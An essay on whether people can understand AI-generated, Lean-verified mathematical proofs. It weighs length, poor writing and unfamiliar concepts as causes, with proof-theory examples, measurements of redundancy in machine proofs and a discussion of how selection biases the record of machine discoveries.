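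Some mathematicians already use models as tutors and critics. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité reports asking them to explain mathematics that is new to him. When a model gives him a promising argument, he usually asks two or three others to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof, but their objections often save him time. AI has also helped readers check human proofs. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil announced Alessandro Masullo's proof of a more general hypothesis, apparently written without AI, and readers then used AI to identify possible problems in it.

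A clear paper used to be evidence that its author understood the subject and could answer questions about it. Even a good machine explanation would not provide that evidence. Hadari and Koberda point out that a text alone no longer shows this understanding in the person who submits it. Collas makes a similar complaint about the ten results OpenAI released in August. People helped prepare those manuscripts, but none was named, so readers had nobody to write to.

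Tao proposes that a result should not be published, even if Lean has verified it, unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, most of the October manuscripts would have to wait until somebody had learnt them well enough to present them. The rule would still allow machine-written explanations, since a person could use one to prepare the talk.

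### Who will pay for the explanations?

Collas says that establishing a proof's correctness takes less work than reading it, repairing it, relating it to what people know and teaching it, which takes years. He argues that AI companies leave this longer work to researchers without paying for it, much as a factory might leave others to deal with its waste.

The economist Campante is more hopeful in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*. He and his colleagues asked readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards they trusted all news less, including the newspaper's own, but they visited its website more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante suggests that people who can work out what an AI has done may likewise become more valuable as that gets harder. The comparison is weak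 in one respect, because newspaper readers pay for their subscriptions, while almost nobody pays directly for an explanation of a theorem.

OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, though it has given no dates. Park wants mathematical institutes to offer "comprehension residencies", paid positions for people who reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs. Residents would have to deliver an explanation instead of a publication.

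## Length, poor exposition or alien concepts: why a proof resists understanding

A proof can be hard to understand because it is too long, because it is badly written, or because it depends on a concept that people lack. How much work it takes to explain the proof depends on which of these is the reason. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) imagined that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis either with a beautiful proof that people can follow or with a dense million-line one that people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand, though a footnote adds that another AI might explain it to them. The proof that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 has about 17 million lines of Lean, but nobody can tell from its length whether it is the kind people can follow or the dense kind.

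### Telling the causes apart

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the purest case of a proof that is hard to understand because of its length. Such a proof works only because a machine can check a huge number of cases that no principle unites. The signs are that each part is easy, the overall plan is clear, and repeated attempts to find a shorter argument fail. The solver's proof that no sequence of 1,161 terms has discrepancy 2 may be an example, since even Tao's general theorem gave no shorter way to get that number.

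Poor exposition is easier to recognise. If somebody can rewrite a proof so that its main idea is clear, using only concepts the field already has, then the problem was the writing. Nine mathematicians did this with OpenAI's unit distance proof, which they reduced to a few pages.

A missing concept is the hardest cause to recognise, because it can look like length. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) discusses the well-known puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A program that tries every arrangement will find that they can't, and its certificate will be a long list of dead ends. A reader who had never thought of using the squares' colours would probably conclude that the proof is simply long. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners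 have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all.

The judgment that a proof is too long to understand is provisional, because someone may later find a short one, and people can rarely show that none exists. Proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, shows how much longer one proof of a theorem can be than another.

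### How a lemma shortens a proof

Suppose you know only that a collection of whole numbers contains 0 and that whenever it contains n, it also contains n + 1. Proving that it contains 65,536 by going up one number at a time takes 65,536 steps.

Lemmas, which are intermediate results, make this much shorter. Using the rule twice shows that whenever the collection contains n, it contains n + 2. Using that lemma twice gives n + 4, and so on up to the sixteenth lemma, which gives n + 65,536. Each lemma takes two steps, so the whole proof takes 32 steps and a final one that applies the sixteenth lemma to 0.

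A new definition does even better. Call a number y strong if adding 2^y to any member of the collection gives another member. Then 0 is strong, because 2⁰ = 1. If y is strong, so is y + 1, because adding 2^y twice is the same as adding 2^(y+1). The strong numbers therefore follow the same rule as the original collection, and we can repeat the construction. Call y doubly strong if adding 2^y to any strong number gives another strong number. Starting from 0, we can show in four steps that 4 is doubly strong. It follows that 0 + 2⁴ = 16 is strong, and that 0 + 2¹⁶ = 65,536 is in the collection.

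With a third definition of this kind, the same four steps reach 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Each definition adds only a few lines, but with none of them the proof would need 2^65,536 steps.

Logicians call it a cut when a proof establishes an intermediate claim and then uses it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts that Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that every cut can be removed from a proof in pure logic without changing its conclusion. Lemmas are therefore never strictly necessary there. But Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed how much longer a proof can become when its cuts are removed. Orevkov used a sequence of examples with nested definitions much like the strong numbers. According to *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity*, the length of the proofs with cuts grows only in proportion to an example's position k in the sequence.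 The shortest proofs without cuts eventually outgrow any fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^k)).

In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of an inference that takes a few pages to derive with a handful of lemmas. Without them, the derivation would be too long to fit in the physical universe.

Stronger axioms can have a similar effect. For a suitable system of axioms S, there is a sentence G that amounts to "no proof of G in S has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had a proof that short in S, G would be false, and checking the proof would give a proof in S that G is false, so S would be inconsistent. G is therefore true if S is consistent. G can also be proved in S by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it, but any such proof must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Adding the axiom "S is consistent" gives a stronger system with a much shorter proof, which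 uses the argument above that G is true if S is consistent. Kurt Gödel announced the general result, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. No computable function limits how much shorter some proofs become in a suitable stronger system.

### What an unfolded concept looks like

If a machine had the concept of a doubly strong number but wrote its proof in terms of the original rule, readers would see tens of thousands of nearly identical steps but not the idea behind them. A proof based on an alien concept but written in human terms could therefore look exactly like one that is merely long.

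Ordinary mathematics would look like this too if people lost their concepts. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) expanded the definitions in Mathlib until only primitive symbols were left. The longest entry, from algebraic geometry, grew to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. On average, the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, while the written length stays about the same. They compare this use of definitions to writing 1,000 instead of a thousand strokes.

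No machine could write out 10¹⁰⁴ symbols either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to parts of mathematics where definitions make the proofs short. This is a good reason to doubt that machine mathematics will consist of very long, shapeless proofs, but the machines' shortcuts might still differ from ours. If they appear in a Lean file as definitions, people can at least read and experiment with them.

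A concept used to find a proof may also be absent from the proof itself. Asvin G. distinguishes explicit concepts, such as colouring the board, which make new kinds of steps possible, from implicit ones, which only affect which steps a solver tries first. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo has implicit concepts in the form of learnt estimates of which moves look promising. A machine with an alien implicit concept could write a proof in familiar terms that doesn't show why the machine chose those steps, and readers would blame the exposition for their difficulty.

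To find an alien concept, researchers would have to look inside the model. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers could locate an internal pattern, measure when it is active and alter it to change the model's behaviour, yet still be unable to say what it represents. Nobody seems to have done this kind of analysis for the decisive step of a mathematical proof.

### Measuring the waste in machine proofs

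Yu and Jia suspect that AI provers produce proofs that cannot be compressed much, but Aryal's measurements suggest otherwise. Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's library, along with smaller AI-written collections, and compared them with Mathlib and two human-written research projects.

An intermediate claim makes a proof shorter only if people would otherwise have to repeat its argument. If the argument has s steps and the proof uses the claim u times, naming the claim pays off when

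(u − 1) · s > u + 1

For example, naming a claim with a ten-step argument shortens the proof if the proof uses the claim twice, because 10 > 3. Naming a claim never shortens the proof if the claim is used only once. The first row of the table gives the share of proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without them. The second compares the savings that the authors achieved with those possible if every repeated piece worth naming were named. The third makes the same comparison for proofs that don't call Lean's automated tools, because these proofs tend to write out the same piece many times.

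| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | Gauss's sphere packing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their claims | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of available savings achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, without automated tools | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

The AI-written proofs contain many intermediate claims that don't shorten the argument, and they repeat reasoning that they could have stated once as a lemma. Both faults can be fixed with existing concepts, which suggests that the problem is poor exposition. Proofs written without AI can have the same problem. Mathlib's proof that a certain 8 × 8 matrix has determinant 1 expands to 561,653 steps because an automated tool kept rewriting the same pieces, of which only 8,156 are distinct.

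These figures need some caution. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once in a proof, but such a claim can still help a reader, as a subheading does. Naming the repeated pieces would also have halved the length of only about 1 per cent of OpenAI's proofs. Mathlib is an unusually polished library. The human research projects are a fairer comparison, but they come from only two efforts.

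More importantly for alien concepts, the method detects only identical pieces. It would miss a general lemma that applies to different cases and would not discover the chessboard colouring. The data can therefore reveal bad writing but can't rule out a missing concept.

### Is a proof clear if every step is clear?

One might think that an incomprehensible formal proof is impossible. The argument runs as follows:

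1. A formal proof is a finite list of steps.
2. Each step applies a rule from a short list, and people can understand every rule on it.
3. So people can understand any step of the proof.
4. Anyone who understands every step of a proof understands the proof.
5. So people can, in principle, understand every formal proof.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of many systems, but not automatically. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes John Robinson's 1965 remark that logicians had traditionally kept each step small enough for a person to grasp "in a single intellectual act". A computer doesn't need such small steps. Still, people can break a large step into smaller ones, so this objection isn't serious.

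The third premise is about any single step of a proof, not all the steps together. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) imagines a proof, stored on a hard drive, that follows standard rules throughout but is too large for anyone to survey. For such a proof, "in principle" would have to mean "with unlimited time and memory", which doesn't help actual mathematicians.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it fails even for a proof of three lines. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, considers the theorem that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². The first proof needs only school algebra:

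(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²
= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)
= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every step is easy to check, but nothing explains why anyone would think to subtract 2abcd and add it back. The second proof introduces the norm of a complex number a + bi, defined as (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so if two numbers are norms, their product is one too. This also explains the formula, since ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of (a + bi)(c + di).

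Henri Poincaré wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and do not think they have understood the proof until they know this. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote a similar remark by Bourbaki, the French group of mathematicians who wrote under a single name. Avigad summarises Hamami and Morris's view as saying that understanding a proof means seeing it as the result of a rational plan and being able to reconstruct that plan. This standard is hard to meet for a proof that a program found by trying combinations, because there may never have been a plan. People may be able to supply one afterwards, as those who rewrote the Robbins proof tried to do.

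A defender of the argument could reply that people with unlimited time could also search for a plan or a better concept. That may be true, but it does not follow from the individual steps being clear.

### Does the proof checker's reward lead to unreadable proofs?

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Alexander Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody can read. He put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the first group, and Lei and Ren have since confirmed this by rewriting it. But he expects machines to produce unreadable proofs soon. In his view, the most important reward in training is the proof checker's verdict. The checker gives the same verdict whether or not a person could follow the proof, so nothing in the training favours readable proofs.

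Published training methods support the first part of this argument. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a model receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts its proof and 0 if not. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also rewards individual steps, but again based only on whether Lean accepts them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a verified proof nobody can read gives mathematicians a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". A model trained on the simpler reward likewise gets at most one bit from each attempt.

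However, a reward that ignores readability doesn't penalise it. Gamburd's conclusion needs the further premise that unreadable proofs are easier to find. That is plausible for a SAT solver, but a language model was trained on human papers and may produce familiar arguments more easily. A long proof also gives it more chances to make a mistake. The models that re-proved Euclid's propositions spelled out more than Heath did, but their proofs were not unreadable.

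The other reply to Gamburd is that training can reward readability as well as correctness. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model trained, partly by reinforcement learning, to shorten Lean proofs. On average, it cut proof length by 87 per cent on one standard set of problems, 57 per cent on another, and 49 per cent on an AI system's proofs for the 2025 Olympiad. These results suggest that much of the proofs' original length was unnecessary.

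But a shorter proof isn't always clearer. A single Lean command that tests six remainders may be shorter than a proof that factors n³ − n, but it explains less. Timothy Gowers, whom Gamburd quotes, has suggested a better goal, which is for machines to prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". Nobody knows how to score that automatically, and asking experts to judge every attempt would be slow and expensive. As a compromise, Aksenov and colleagues propose directing AI agents towards areas where good definitions shorten many proofs. That might encourage machines to introduce useful concepts, though concepts that are useful to a machine may still be hard for people.

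Gamburd's argument therefore gives a reason to expect unreadable proofs wherever a laboratory rewards only correctness and long or tangled proofs are the easiest correct ones for machines to produce, but it doesn't show that unreadable proofs are inevitable.

### Biases in the record

The known cases are not a fair sample of what machines can find. Language models learn from human texts, so their ideas tend to resemble human ones, and convergence looks more common than it would for machines that worked independently. Gamburd describes a test by the number theorist Peter Sarnak that would remove this bias. A prover given no outside data or theory would have to decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep statement already proved, is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because the known proof depends on large theories that people built over decades. EQP and the SAT solvers worked without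 human texts, but they searched with a few simple rules and had little opportunity to develop concepts.

People also choose the problems, often ones where existing methods seem promising, and state them in human vocabulary, which again favours convergence. *Mathematics* (2025) describes the Birch Test, a proposed standard for AI discoveries named after Bryan Birch. It forbids people to choose the data, the literature or the algorithm, and requires a result that is non-trivial and meaningful to an expert. The ban on human choices would reduce the bias, but the need for an expert to find the result meaningful would bring it back. A result based on an alien concept would fail the test, so a list of discoveries that passed could not show that alien concepts are rare.

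Publication probably biases the record in the same direction, though less clearly. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, but did not say whether readability affected the choice. A laboratory that wants quick praise from experts has a reason to prefer results they can follow. But OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof when hardly anyone could explain it, so it does not hold back everything that is hard to read.

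Some results may be unexplained only because nobody has had time to study them. By late November 2026, the October manuscripts were seven weeks old, and many had probably never had a careful expert reader, so they should not all be counted as evidence for alien concepts. The results that people have already explained are also a biased sample, since those closest to familiar mathematics are likely to be explained first.

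Nobody knows how large these effects are, so we can't subtract one from another. A fairer study would take a random sample of verified machine proofs, including ones the developers had not planned to publish, and pay experts to spend a fixed time on each. The experts would record whether they could explain the proof and, if so, whether they had needed only better writing or a new concept. The proofs they could not explain would go to a second group, and later to a third, because one failed attempt isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a missing concept, a long proof or a tired reader.
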